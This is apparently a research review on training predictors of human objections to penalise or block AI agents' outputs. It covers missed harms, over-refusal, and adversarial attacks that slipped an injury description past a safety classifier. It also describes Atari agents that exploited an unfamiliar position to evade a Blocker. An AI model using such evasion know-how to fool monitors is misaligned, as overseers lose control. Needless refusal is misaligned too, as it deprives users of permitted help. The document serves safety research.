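These results assume that the simulator catches the 20 harms the agent overlooks at the same rate as the other 80, which may not be true. At the first threshold, it misses 30 of the 100 harmful outputs, and those 30 could include all 20 that the agent approves. The penalty would then stop only harms that the agent would have stopped anyway, and the simulator would still flag 297 harmless outputs. The stricter threshold misses only 10 of the 100, so it stops at least 10 of the 20.

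| Simulator | Harmful outputs that get through | False alarms | Total cost if k = 99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 0 | 1,980 |
| Catches 70%, independent errors | 6 | 297 | 891 |
| Catches 70%, greatest overlap | 20 | 297 | 2,277 |
| Catches 90%, independent errors | 2 | 1,188 | 1,386 |
| Catches 90%, greatest overlap | 10 | 1,188 | 2,178 |

If the errors are independent, the first threshold cuts the total loss by more than half. If they overlap as much as possible, both thresholds are worse than having no penalty. To do no worse than having no penalty, the simulator has to stop at least 3 of the 20 harms at the first threshold and at least 12 at the stricter one.

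Raising the simulator's catch rate from 70% to 90% reduces the number of harmful outputs that get through from 6 to 2, while the overlap can raise that number from 6 to 20. The overlap therefore matters at least as much as the simulator's accuracy. Testing the simulator on a general sample of harmful outputs wouldn't reveal the overlap, so developers would have to test it on harmful outputs that the agent had approved.

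Safety classifiers share many of their errors. In *Jev-as-a-Reward*, Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026) tested Jev, a commercial model that estimates the probability that a response is harmful. Of 267 responses that people had labelled harmful, Jev confidently passed 30. Another classifier, Llama-Guard-3, confidently missed about 11% of the harmful responses, so it would have missed about 3 of those 30 if its errors were independent of Jev's. It actually missed 15, and a third classifier, WildGuard, missed 16.

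An agent and a human simulator may differ from each other more than three safety classifiers do, but some harms may be hard for any model to recognise. People examined responses from a language model trained with Jev's score as its reward, and they labelled as harmful 10 responses that Jev had confidently passed. GPT-4o-mini caught none of the 10, and two much stronger models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, caught one each.

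Lee and colleagues also measured how a stricter threshold would perform if uncertain cases went to a second judge instead of being penalised. When Jev decided only cases where its confidence was at least 93%, it sent 19.4% of responses to the second judge and still passed 11.2% of the harmful ones. Requiring 99% confidence cut the share of harmful responses it passed to 1.9%, but sent 63% of all responses to the second judge. The second judge also makes mistakes. In the human-labelled sample, GPT-4o-mini caught 7 of the 9 harmful responses where Jev had low confidence in its judgement, but it also flagged 58% of the harmless ones, compared with 26% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

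### Measured refusals of harmless requests

The best-measured false alarms are refusals by language models. A person who asks "How to kill a python process" wants to stop a computer program, but a model may refuse because of the words "kill a python". *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) uses this example to explain why training a model to refuse more harmful requests can also make it refuse harmless ones that resemble them, which researchers call over-refusal. The two main collections of these harmless requests are XSTest, which has 250 handwritten prompts, and OR-Bench, which has 80,000 prompts.

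Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, a model released in September, reports both kinds of error. Anthropic tested several models on harmful and harmless requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages. It ran each test without standing instructions and again with those used on claude.ai, which include safety instructions. Each pair of figures in the table shows the rate without and then with these instructions. The last column is calculated from those figures, assuming that 1% of requests are harmful.

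| Model | Harmful requests it helped with | Harmless requests it refused | Extra refusals per harmful answer prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 5.33%, then 0.47% | 0%, then 0.34% | 7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.66%, then 1.46% | 0.09%, then 0.47% | 17 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 3.06%, then 0.46% | 0.01%, then 0.59% | 22 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.33%, then 0.80% | 0.59%, then 1.54% | 37 |

The instructions made all four models safer but also more likely to refuse harmless requests. If a harmful answer is 99 times as bad as a needless refusal, the instructions were worth using for every model. They probably cause needless refusals less often in ordinary traffic, because the harmless requests in the test all concerned sensitive subjects and most ordinary requests are nothing like them.

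Those tests left out the separate classifiers that guard Anthropic's models, where Anthropic accepted many more false alarms. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its biology and chemistry classifiers sent most requests on those subjects to a less capable model. Together with the classifiers for cybersecurity and for attempts to copy the model, they intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions, counting correct interventions. Some users were affected much more. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, the testing company Vals AI saw refusals on nearly 100% of its biology and cybersecurity questions.

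Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company chose this because misuse in biology could be catastrophic. The alternative was to delay the release by weeks or months. In August, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules to describe harmless uses in more detail and retrained it, which reduced the number of biology requests it diverted by about 85%. Anthropic says the new classifier still generally catches harmful and dual-use research requests, but the announcement gives no rate of missed harms for either version, so readers can't calculate from it how many false alarms there were for each harm prevented.

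Unlike moving τ, retraining can reduce both kinds of error at once, because a better classifier can separate requests that the old one confused.

Sending a request to another model also reduces the loss from each false alarm, since the user still gets an answer. If this halves the loss, k doubles from 99 to 198 and the break-even probability falls from 1% to about 0.5%, which justifies a stricter threshold.

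A refusal rate alone doesn't show whether a model is careful or merely unhelpful. *RefusalBench* (2026) tests 19 models on 141 prompts about biological research, and on a separate set of 15 that a model should refuse because they request usable steps towards an explicitly harmful goal. It runs each of those 15 five times per model. A model that refused everything would score perfectly on the 15, and only the 141 would reveal the problem. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index that combines refusals of harmful requests with answers to harmless ones. Any such index must weight the two kinds of error against each other, so it implies a value of k even if nobody states one.

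### Valuable plans and timid agents

Some false alarms are worse than others, but counting errors treats them all the same. If people object to what they don't understand, the simulator will tend to flag the most original plans, and some of these may be the most valuable. To develop captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, scientists isolated toxic components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. Anthropic gives this as an example of how hard it is to tell beneficial from harmful biology. Someone who saw only the plan to extract the toxins might well object.

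In the worked example, suppose that 10 of the 9,900 harmless outputs are worth 500 each and the rest are worth 1. A simulator that flagged 3% of the harmless outputs would raise 297 false alarms. If it chose them at random, it would lose about 150 in value from the 10 valuable outputs. If it flagged all 10 because they were unfamiliar, it would lose 5,000 from them. Stopping 14 harms saves only 1,386 when k is 99, so in the second case the penalty would do more harm than good.

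The count also treats the agent's outputs as fixed, but training changes them. An agent that can't tell which outputs will be penalised may learn to refuse whenever a request looks risky. Lee and colleagues trained two small language models using Jev's scores. For harmful prompts, the reward was higher when Jev rated the response less likely to be harmful. For all other prompts, it was higher when the model didn't refuse. They then tested the models on XSTest and on OR-Bench-Hard, a set of 1,319 harmless prompts that language models often mistake for harmful ones.

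| Model and test | Harmless prompts refused before training | After training (two runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, XSTest | 8.4% | 10.0% and 20.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, OR-Bench-Hard | 17.9% | 47.8% and 76.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, XSTest | 8.0% | 6.0% and 7.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, OR-Bench-Hard | 28.7% | 25.6% and 15.7% |

In the earlier test on labelled responses, Jev never confidently flagged a harmless response as harmful. Yet one of the Qwen models trained on its scores refused more than three-quarters of the harder prompts, despite the reward for answering. The Llama models refused fewer than before. A simulator's false-alarm rate on a fixed set of outputs therefore poorly predicts how many harmless outputs developers will lose once an agent has trained on its scores.

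Adding a reward for helpfulness helps, but not reliably. With this reward, the two Qwen runs refused 70.2% and 26.6% of the harder prompts. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) describes a similar method that averages two rewards on harmless prompts, one for a useful answer and one for not refusing. It scores refusals on a scale from 1 to 5, where a response that declines the exact request but offers a useful alternative scores 2, and one that scolds the user or ends the conversation scores 5. By this standard, two agents that refuse equally often can differ greatly in how bad their refusals are for users.

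People who meet too many refusals can also switch to another system. The founder of a company that routes requests to different AI models told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of its interventions (*Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026). False alarms can lead to more harmful outputs if they drive users to a system with weaker safeguards.

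### Whose objections count

All these figures depend on someone deciding which outputs are harmful, and people often disagree. Lee and colleagues asked two people to label 200 responses using the same written guidelines. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.21, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The sample deliberately included responses on which two classifiers disagreed, so agreement would probably be higher for ordinary outputs.

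The disagreement was greatest for responses that Jev had confidently passed and another classifier had flagged. After the researchers resolved disagreements, 13.3% of these responses were labelled "harmful". About a third would count as harmful if one person's objection were enough, and none if both people had to object. The same classifier can therefore appear to miss many harms or none, depending on how developers combine two people's opinions.

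Tests of refusals tend to miss this problem. In *RefusalBench*, the prompts that a model should refuse had to be specific enough for independent reviewers to agree that it should refuse them. This makes the results easier to interpret, but it leaves out the cases where a human simulator would have the most trouble determining whose view to predict.

Advice for drug users is one such case. When a user asked for an injection dose, Claude Fable 5.1 declined to give one but described how to inject more safely. Anthropic counted many such answers as harmful because they included practical detail, even if they discouraged drug use. It notes that its grading is deliberately conservative. A health worker might think the harm comes from refusing to give such advice.

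Averaging people's views can hide a minority's objections. Suppose that 90% of people would rate an output 2 and the other 10%, who would bear its consequences, would rate it −8. The average is 1, so with τ = 0 there is no penalty. Developers could instead model several groups separately and penalise an output if any group objects. But if ten groups each objected independently to 3% of harmless outputs, the false-alarm rate would be about 26%. In the worked example, roughly 2,600 harmless outputs would be penalised instead of 297. The number would be lower if the groups' objections overlapped.

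The false alarms may also fall mainly on particular groups. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) found that small language models refused harmless requests about criminal law more often when the prompt invoked legal authority. The paper cites a similar finding in cybersecurity, where stating that the user had authorisation increased refusals. Investigators and security staff have legitimate reasons to ask about crime, so an average over all users may understate how many harmless outputs they lose.

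Not every objection justifies a penalty. ABC News' *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (2026) covers a study that found major AI models are likely to refuse to criticise restrictive leaders. A human simulator could learn the same reluctance from raters who live under such leaders, and could predict their objections perfectly. More accurate predictions can't settle whether those refusals are false alarms, because that is a political question.

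## Whether a predictor can be trained to err on the side of caution

Most of the predictors that researchers have proved to be cautious are idealised, and no real computer could run them on a realistic task. For a neural network that predicts human verdicts, developers must use ordinary training methods, which offer weaker guarantees. They can easily train such a network to predict rejection more often, but it is harder to make it do so for outputs unlike its training data, where caution matters most.

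### Weighting missed harms more heavily

Suppose that H(x) comes from a classifier that estimates the probability p that an output is harmful. Training adjusts the classifier to reduce its loss, a number that grows as its estimates get further from the labels. To make the classifier cautious, developers can count the loss on harmful examples k times:

loss on a harmful example = −k·log(p),

loss on a harmless example = −log(1 − p).

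If the true probability of harm is q, the estimate with the lowest average loss is

p = kq/(kq + 1 − q).

With k = 1, this is q. With k = 99, an output with a 1% chance of harm gets an estimate of 50%, and one with a 10% chance gets 92%. Rejecting outputs with estimates above 50% then means rejecting those with more than a 1% chance of harm. That 1% is the break-even probability when a missed harm is 99 times as bad as a false alarm. Developers could get the same rule by training with k = 1 and rejecting outputs with estimates above 1%.

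If training were perfect, this choice wouldn't matter. Autor and colleagues tested whether it matters in practice, using one neural network that diagnoses chest X-rays and another that classifies everyday images. In each test they picked one class, such as pneumonia, and weighted it 99 times as heavily as the others. They trained the first version of each network with these weights. They trained the second without them, then applied the formula above to its estimates. They ran each version five times and scored both by the weighted loss, which only the first version had trained on.

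| Class given extra weight | Loss with weighted training | Loss when weighted afterwards | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.805 | 0.749 | 7.0% |
| Pneumothorax | 0.370 | 0.347 | 6.2% |
| Cardiomegaly | 0.401 | 0.383 | 4.5% |
| Infiltration | 0.214 | 0.211 | 1.4% |
| Cats | 0.033 | 0.024 | 27.3% |
| Maple trees | 0.188 | 0.159 | 15.4% |

Weighting after training did better than weighted training in every case. For every class except infiltration, its worst run beat the best run of weighted training. The final decisions improved less than the estimates. Their value rose by 5.8% for pneumonia and 2.3% for pneumothorax, by less than 1% for the two kinds of everyday image, and not at all on average for the other two conditions. Without the adjustment afterwards, unweighted training did much worse than weighted training.

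Autor and colleagues explain this by separating what a classifier learns from how it uses that knowledge. A heavy weight gives the right incentive for decisions but can weaken the incentive to learn. Suppose that a group of X-rays has a 30% chance of showing pneumonia, and that closer study would split it into two halves with chances of 10% and 50%. Under the unweighted loss, learning to tell the halves apart reduces the average loss by about 0.10. Under the 99-to-1 loss, scaled so that the two weights average 1, it reduces the loss by only about 0.008, so training does little to teach the distinction. The reduction is small because the estimates that minimise this loss are nearly the same for the two halves, at 92% and 99%.

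The effect can reverse near the break-even point. If a group with a 1% chance splits into halves with chances of 0% and 2%, the weighted loss rewards the distinction slightly more than the unweighted loss does. Autor and colleagues accept that weighted training might be better for tasks where the early stages of learning are very easy.

Moving the threshold after training also means that developers don't have to retrain the classifier if they change their minds about how bad each kind of error is, as *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* (2025) points out. The same paper warns that probabilities that are accurate on average can be wrong for individual outputs. Among outputs with an estimated 0.5% chance of harm, one in ten might really have a 5% chance and the rest none. A threshold of 1% would let all of them through.

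Developers can also give each example its own weight, since some missed harms are much worse than others. *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation* (2026) describes several ways to do this, such as multiplying each example's loss by its weight or showing the heavily weighted examples more often. Another way is to train the model to predict a signed number whose sign gives the verdict and whose size gives the weight. This number resembles H(x), which measures how bad an output would seem as well as whether a person would object.

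As with the poisoned burritos, extra weight helps only with kinds of harm that the training data contains. Moving the threshold rejects some unfamiliar outputs, but only those that already score fairly low.

### Using the lowest score from several models

Instead of one human simulator, developers can train several and use the lowest score:

H_low(x) = min(H₁(x), H₂(x), …, H_m(x)).

An ensemble is several models used together. Models trained on the same labels should score familiar outputs similarly but may generalise differently to unfamiliar ones, so that at least one gives a low score. Using a low quantile, such as the second-lowest of five scores, is less strict than using the lowest. The scores below are invented, with τ = 0.

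| Plan | Scores from five models | Average | Second-lowest | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bolt the outer doors | 8, 7, 7, 7, 6 | 7 | 7 | 6 |
| Carry out a plan whose video is unlike any in the training data | 6, 5, 3, 1, −5 | 2 | 1 | −5 |
| Raise a screen between two frames of the video | 8, 7, 7, 7, 6 | 7 | 7 | 6 |

Using the lowest score stops the plan with the strange video, but using the average or the second-lowest score would let it through. None of these rules stops the screen, because all five models rate its video as normal.

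The best choice of quantile depends on how often the models make the same mistakes. Suppose that each model misses 30% of harmful outputs and flags 3% of harmless ones, and that their errors are independent.

| Score used | Missed-harm rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| One model's score | 30% | 3% |
| Lowest of five | 0.2% | 14.1% |
| Second-lowest of five | 3.1% | 0.8% |
| Middle of five | 16.3% | 0.03% |

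Using the second-lowest score works better than using a single model on both measures. But if all five models always made the same mistakes, every row would be the same as the first.

Real ensembles fall somewhere in between. In *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (2019), Reddy, Dragan and colleagues trained every ensemble member on the same data and varied only the random starting point. They found that this was enough to make disagreement a useful sign of uncertainty. Daniel Ziegler, whose team trained classifiers to detect injuries in stories, said in the AXRP interview that ensembles work but are expensive. His team varied the training settings and the data but built every member from the same base model, and he thought an ensemble could be much more diverse.

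Models can also disagree because people do. Ziegler's interviewer described a study of language reward models in which it was hard to separate a model's lack of knowledge from uncertainty in the question itself. Under the penalty, either kind of uncertainty could justify an objection, but more labels would resolve only the first.

### Searching for outputs the predictor wrongly approves

A predictor's worst mistakes may never appear in an ordinary sample of outputs. In adversarial training, developers search for examples that the predictor gets wrong, label them correctly, retrain the predictor and search again.

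Reddy and colleagues search for such examples without letting the agent act. They first train a model of how the environment behaves, then use it to construct hypothetical behaviour for a person to label as good, unsafe or neutral. To choose each piece of behaviour z, they maximise

J(z) + c·log P(z),

where J(z) measures how useful a label would be, P(z) is how likely the behaviour is according to the model of the environment, and c sets how realistic it has to be. They use four versions of J, which look for

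- behaviour on which the ensemble disagrees most
- behaviour with the highest predicted reward, in case the prediction is wrong
- behaviour with the lowest predicted reward, to collect more examples of danger
- behaviour least like anything a person has already labelled.

In one test, an agent had to reach a goal in one corner of a map while avoiding a trap near the opposite corner. During training it started beside the goal, so it almost never came across the trap, but in the final test it started beside the trap. When people labelled only the agent's behaviour in training, the reward model didn't learn about the trap, and the agent failed 75% of the time. When people labelled hypothetical behaviour, the reward model recognised every unsafe position, and the agent never entered one.

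This is direct evidence that developers can extend a predictor's caution to situations the agent hasn't visited. But these experiments replaced people with programs that always gave the correct label. With real people, the search could correct a simulator that disagreed with them, but it couldn't correct mistakes in the labels they gave.

With c at zero, the search can also produce hypothetical behaviour that is too strange for a person to judge. That setting worked best on the map, where the test situation was deliberately unlike training, but realistic behaviour worked best in a car-racing game.

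*Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) automates the labelling as well. Its method searches for responses that a reward model scores above an ordinary response but that two reward models score very differently. It assumes these responses are probably bad, adds about 1,000 of them to the training data, each as the worse response in a comparison, and trains a new reward model from scratch. After two rounds, the search no longer succeeded. That makes the new model robust to this search, though a different one might still find errors. The method also can't find mistakes that both reward models share.

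### The injury classifier

The best-known attempt to train a highly reliable filter is *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022). It used a small language model that read three sentences of a fan-fiction story and proposed a fourth. A classifier estimated the probability that the new sentence introduced or worsened an injury, which stood in for a catastrophe. If the estimate was too high, the system discarded the sentence and generated another.

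To make the classifier cautious, Ziegler and colleagues let people label training examples "unsure" and counted those examples as injuries. Because injuries were rare, they also repeated the injury examples up to five times in training. They then set the threshold by asking people which sentence they preferred in each of a series of pairs. A preference rate of 50% would mean that filtering did not make the stories worse, and they chose the strictest threshold that kept the rate above 48%, after allowing for sampling error. At that threshold, the system rejected any sentence with an estimated chance of injury above about 0.2%.

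On about 100,000 new examples, the first classifier missed 2 of 2,447 injuries and flagged 25.5% of the harmless sentences. Filtering reduced the share of new sentences with an injury from 2.4% to about 0.003%, with a 95% confidence interval from 0 to 0.007%. People still preferred the filtered sentences to unfiltered ones 49.3% of the time, because the system could nearly always replace a rejected sentence with one that was just as good. Ziegler told AXRP that such a strict threshold would probably reduce quality more in tasks with fewer good answers.

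Ziegler and colleagues got these results before any adversarial training. They then hired people to write descriptions of injuries that the classifier would miss, used the language model GPT-3 to paraphrase the successful ones, and built a tool that suggested the word changes most likely to lower the classifier's estimate. In an informal test, one contractor found a successful attack every 20 minutes with the tool, but only one in three and a half hours without it.

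Training on these examples roughly doubled the time people needed to find a new attack with the tool. On ordinary stories, the final classifier let through injuries at a rate of about 0.002%, which was not measurably different from the first classifier's rate.

Later that year Redwood Research, the organisation behind the project, said its original announcement had been too positive. It had hoped for a system that never described an injury, as far as anyone could tell, and fell well short. A researcher using the tool took about 40 minutes to write a passage in which a man's eyes explode and he dies instantly. The classifier gave the passage a 0.10% chance of containing an injury, which was low enough to pass.

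Redwood Research thought the examples were part of the problem. The attack writers had tried to lower the classifier's estimate as far as possible, so most of the injuries they described were indirect or ambiguous, and the training data had few disguised descriptions of clear injuries. The team had also retrained the classifier only once while collecting attacks with the tool, so contractors could keep reusing the same tricks. Redwood Research suspected that the classifier had learned to recognise the style of the attacks rather than to detect injuries better. Its models were small, and even with a threshold of 50% they accepted more than 99% of a separate set of attacks written with the tool. Redwood Research therefore didn't take the result as evidence that adversarial training can't work.

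The project shows that a predictor can perform much worse on unfamiliar inputs than on familiar ones. A strict threshold made the predictor very reliable on ordinary stories, but a determined person could still get an obvious injury past it in under an hour.

Ziegler later advised defining the catastrophe narrowly and training the classifier to reject a wider class of outputs around it. In the experiment, even ambiguous injuries counted as failures, so the classifier had no safety margin. To apply this advice to the penalty, developers would ask raters to object to anything resembling the harm they want to prevent. The predictor would then flag harmless outputs near the boundary, but small errors in where it draws the line would no longer let real harms through.

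### Calibrating the threshold on human labels

Unlike these methods, conformal risk control gives developers a reliable figure for how much harm will get through. It does this by using a separate set of human labels to choose the threshold. *CORA* (2026) applies it to agents that operate mobile apps.

Suppose that people label n outputs that played no part in training, and let m(τ) be the number of harmful ones that pass a threshold τ. For a target α, developers choose the lowest τ for which

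(m(τ) + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α.

The added 1 counts the next output as if it were harmful and passed. If that output comes from the same source as the labelled ones, the probability that it is harmful and passes is at most α, averaged over the sets of outputs that developers might have labelled. This holds however inaccurate the predictor is, although a worse predictor will need a stricter threshold.

For example, suppose α is 1% and people label 999 outputs, 20 of them as harmful. Up to nine harmful outputs can pass, because (9 + 1)/1,000 is exactly 1%. If the ninth-highest score among the harmful outputs is 1.6 and the tenth-highest is 1.4, developers set τ just above 1.4.

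The guarantee is weaker than it may sound, because nine of the 20 harmful outputs still pass, a missed-harm rate of 45%. To limit that rate instead, developers can apply the same formula to the harmful outputs alone. If none of the 20 may pass, the formula limits the rate to 1/21, or 4.8%. A limit of 1% would require at least 99 harmful examples. If only 2% of outputs are harmful, people would have to label about 5,000 outputs to find that many. To limit catastrophes to one in a million outputs, developers using the original formula would need at least 999,999 labelled outputs, with no catastrophic ones among those that pass.

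Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, compare this kind of guarantee with a stronger one. The first holds on average over possible sets of labels, so an unlucky set can still produce a threshold that is too lenient. Under the stronger guarantee, the threshold meets the target with a chosen probability, such as 90%. This usually requires more labels and gives a more conservative threshold, so Schirmer and colleagues recommend it when a single failure would be serious.

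Their experiments calibrated a limit on false alarms and measured how many harmful outputs the monitor then caught. Both kinds of threshold kept false alarms under control, but the catch rate depended on the classifier. A classifier trained for the task caught nearly all the harmful outputs, while a general-purpose classifier, tested on another set of conversations, caught less than 80%.

On mathematics problems, with false alarms limited to about 30%, a separate checking model caught more than 90% of wrong solutions, while relying on the confidence of the model that wrote them caught about half. This supports using a second rater, although these problems had known answers and human approval is harder to check.

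Labels used for calibration also have to stay out of training, or the predictor may fit them too closely and look safer than it is. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *A Domain-Agnostic Scalable AI Safety Ensuring Framework*, developed a more conservative test for developers who want to use the same labels for training and calibration. They prove that the trade-off between safety and performance improves as the number of labels grows.

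*Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) adjusts machine ratings to limit the harm that people would report. As with other safety constraints, a model can meet this limit by never answering.

### When new outputs differ from the labelled ones

All the guarantees based on a fixed threshold assume that new outputs and the labelled ones are exchangeable, which means that shuffling them together wouldn't change the probabilities of what developers observe. A threshold calibrated on customer-service emails therefore offers no guarantee about financial transactions.

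Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, measured what happens when this assumption fails. Language models did tasks such as answering questions and finding names in text, and the system withheld answers that seemed unreliable. Kotte calibrated the threshold for withholding answers on one dataset and applied it to another on which the model's error rate was above the target. In 14 of 16 cases, the error rate among the answers the system did not withhold exceeded the target.

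Kotte also derives how much any system has to withhold. Let μ be the share of all outputs that are bad and α the largest acceptable share among those that get through. If the system withholds a share w, the bad outputs that get through make up at most α(1 − w) of the total, and those withheld make up at most w. So μ can't exceed α(1 − w) + w, which means

w ≥ (μ − α)/(1 − α).

If 10% of outputs are harmful and the limit is 1% of released outputs, the system has to withhold at least 9.1% of all outputs, even with a perfect predictor. A threshold set when harm was rarer might withhold only 3%, which is too few to meet the limit.

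Developers could instead keep adjusting the system while it runs. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, leave the penalty's form fixed and change its weight λ after each action:

new λ = old λ + η(ℓ − α),

where ℓ is the harm observed, from 0 to 1, α is the target rate and η sets how fast λ changes. With η = 0.1 and α = 0.05, one full violation raises λ by 0.095, and each harmless action lowers it by 0.005. It takes 19 harmless actions to cancel one violation. Overman and Bayati prove that the average harm approaches the target or falls below it, even if the situations change in the worst possible way.

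This was tested on a language model playing a text-based adventure game. Five smaller models each scored the possible actions on one ethical concern, such as honesty, and the penalty grew as an action's scores moved away from those of the safest action available. Without the penalty, the agent committed avoidable violations in 21.5% of steps. With the penalty and a target of 10%, the rate was 10.9%, and average reward fell only from 54 to 49.

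The guarantee requires a safe fallback action and accurate reports of harm. The method adjusts only after harm has happened, so Overman and Bayati consider it less suitable for extremely rare catastrophes. If harm goes undetected, as when the SmartVault's owner never discovers a theft, the update treats the action as harmless and weakens the penalty.

Kotte found a similar limit. When the change between datasets was gradual, adjusting the threshold after each answer cut violations from 60% to 4%. When the change was abrupt, this method failed as often as the fixed threshold, however quickly the threshold adjusted. A monitor that also learned whether the withheld answers were correct avoided this failure, but using it would require developers to check every answer.

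### Asking a person

An uncertain predictor can pass the decision to a person. *Taming Variability* (2025) describes a single calibrated gate that can release an output, withhold it, request a new one or pass it to a more capable judge. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026), a model that checks answers searches the web and tries again when it is uncertain, and sends the answer for human review only if it is still uncertain. Calibration on human labels limits the error rate among the answers the model judges by itself.

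That limit covers both kinds of error together, which can hide missed harms. If 2% of outputs are harmful, a judge that approves everything has an error rate of 2%. Developers who care more about missed harms than false alarms would need a separate limit on missed harms.

Suppose, as before, that a false alarm has a loss of 1, a missed harm has a loss of 99, and asking a person has a loss of 0.2. If an output has a probability p of harm, approving it has an expected loss of 99p and penalising it has an expected loss of 1 − p. If the person is always right, asking has the lowest expected loss when p is between about 0.2% and 80%.

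The range is much narrower if the person can be fooled. If they miss half of the harmful outputs but never raise a false alarm, asking has an expected loss of 0.2 + 49.5p and is the best option only when p is between about 0.4% and 1.6%. Above that, the predictor should object without asking, because the person is too likely to approve something harmful. Human review is therefore a poor substitute for a cautious predictor when an output might have been designed to look good.

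The predictor also has to estimate its own uncertainty, because it won't request help when it is confidently wrong. In Kotte's experiments, language models reported an average confidence of 74% to 97%, while their error rates ranged from 3% to 80%, and they were most overconfident where they were most often wrong. Disagreement between the members of an ensemble can reveal some of this uncertainty.

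When a person reviews an output the predictor is uncertain about, their answer can become a new training label, so similar outputs may not need review again. Reddy and colleagues suggest using these reviews to decide when a predictor is ready. If the person finds the predictor's most uncertain cases easy, the predictor can still learn from them. If the person finds them ambiguous too, more labels of the same kind may not help much.

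### Choosing the labels for unfamiliar examples

Developers may have some control over how a predictor treats inputs it can't assess. *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (2024) studied reward models trained to tell true responses from false ones. It calls an example unfamiliar if predicting its reward requires knowledge the model doesn't have. As new inputs became less familiar, the reward models' predictions moved towards the typical label of the unfamiliar examples in their training data.

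In one version of the experiment, half of the familiar training examples were true and half were false, but all the unfamiliar ones were true. Predictions on very unfamiliar inputs therefore shifted towards approval. A human simulator could learn the same bias if raters tend to approve difficult outputs when unsure.

The result also suggests a remedy, which is to have raters object whenever they can't assess an output. The simulator may then learn to give low scores to outputs beyond its own knowledge. Ziegler and colleagues did something similar when they treated "unsure" as an injury, but they didn't test whether this made the classifier more cautious about unfamiliar stories.

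Like a conservative concept, this kind of caution would cover harms that nobody has listed, but it would also cause false alarms about original ideas. It wouldn't stop the screen in the SmartVault, because the video looks familiar.

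## What happened when agents were penalised by learned models of human objections

In a handful of experiments, a learned model of human judgement has penalised some of the actions an agent chose. None uses the penalty formula exactly. Most subtract a fixed amount whenever the model predicts a human objection, and in several the model can also stop the action.

### A Blocker for Atari games

In *Trial without Error* (2017), Saunders, Sastry and colleagues built and tested the human-intervention system from Evans's slides. They wanted agents to learn three Atari games without a single catastrophe, even at the start of training.

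Losing at an Atari game does no real harm, so the researchers had to choose which events to count as catastrophes. They chose moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting the player's own defensive barriers in Space Invaders, and losing a life on the first level of Road Runner. An agent can avoid each of these by changing course at the last moment, so the overseer only had to recognise imminent danger.

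For the first four and a half hours, one of the researchers oversaw a slowed-down game. Whenever the agent proposed a catastrophic action, the overseer substituted a safe one and the agent received a penalty. The researchers trained a neural network, the Blocker, to reproduce the overseer's decisions from the screen image and the proposed action. The Blocker then oversaw another 12 to 24 hours of play at full speed.

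The Blocker is a human simulator that predicts only whether the overseer would have stopped the action. To avoid missed harms, Saunders and colleagues started from a threshold so strict that the Blocker also stopped many harmless actions. They then relaxed it until the agent could learn the game. They didn't need to estimate how much worse a catastrophe was than a false alarm, because they could tell from the agent's progress when there were too many false alarms.

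Agents without oversight caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. Agents supervised by the overseer and then the Blocker caused none in Pong or Space Invaders and still learned to play well. In Road Runner, the death rate fell from one death every 200 frames to one every 10,000.

Saunders and colleagues also tested the penalty without the block. In Pong and Road Runner, they made the penalty larger than any reward the agent could get in a game, so it could never gain by causing a catastrophe. These agents caused far fewer catastrophes than those without oversight, but they never stopped causing them.

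In Pong, an agent that had mastered the game still attempted catastrophes because of forgetting. The researchers counted how often it made these attempts, which the Blocker then prevented.

| How the agent chose actions | Attempts per game while still learning | Attempts per game with learning switched off |
|---|---|---|
| At random, according to its own probabilities | 0.012 | 0.003 |
| Always the most probable action | 0.079 | 0 |

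While the agent was still learning, the probability it gave to a catastrophic action drifted between one in a billion and 30%. Once it had learned to avoid the forbidden zone, it no longer received the penalties that had taught it to do so, and it gradually forgot. Better predictions from the Blocker wouldn't have fixed this, because the problem was in how the agent learned. These were small networks that learned each game from scratch, so the result may not carry over to large language models.

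### Why Road Runner was harder

In the game Road Runner, an agent can score more by dying at the right moment, because it then repeats part of the first level, where it earns more points than it would on the second. With an early version of the Blocker, the agent rarely died for 16 million frames, then began dying almost as often as an agent without oversight. It had learned to run along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait there for the coyote. Saunders and colleagues think the Blocker failed to prevent these deaths because that position looked unlike anything in its training data.

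They then spent 20 minutes correcting labelling mistakes in its 20,000 training frames and retrained it. The death rate fell to a twentieth of its level with the early version.

The Pong Blocker was much more robust. It stopped every catastrophe attempted by several other agents, including one that had previously earned rewards for entering the forbidden zone. Catastrophes in Pong all look much the same, with the paddle near the bottom of the screen, whereas a bird can meet a coyote in many places.

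Anyone watching the bird wait in the corner would have objected, so the overseer's judgement was sound and the model failed to predict it. Because the researchers chose catastrophes that a person could see coming, their results can't show how the method would handle the screen in the SmartVault, which a person wouldn't notice.

### The cost of the labels

Saunders and colleagues estimate the overseer's time as

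time = (seconds per label) × (observations per catastrophe) × (catastrophes needed).

For Pong this was 0.8 × 166 × 120 seconds, or about 4.4 hours. The 166 was low because an untrained agent often attempts catastrophes. It rose to about 100,000 once the agent had learned to avoid them. Collecting the same 120 examples from an agent that careful would have taken about 110 days.

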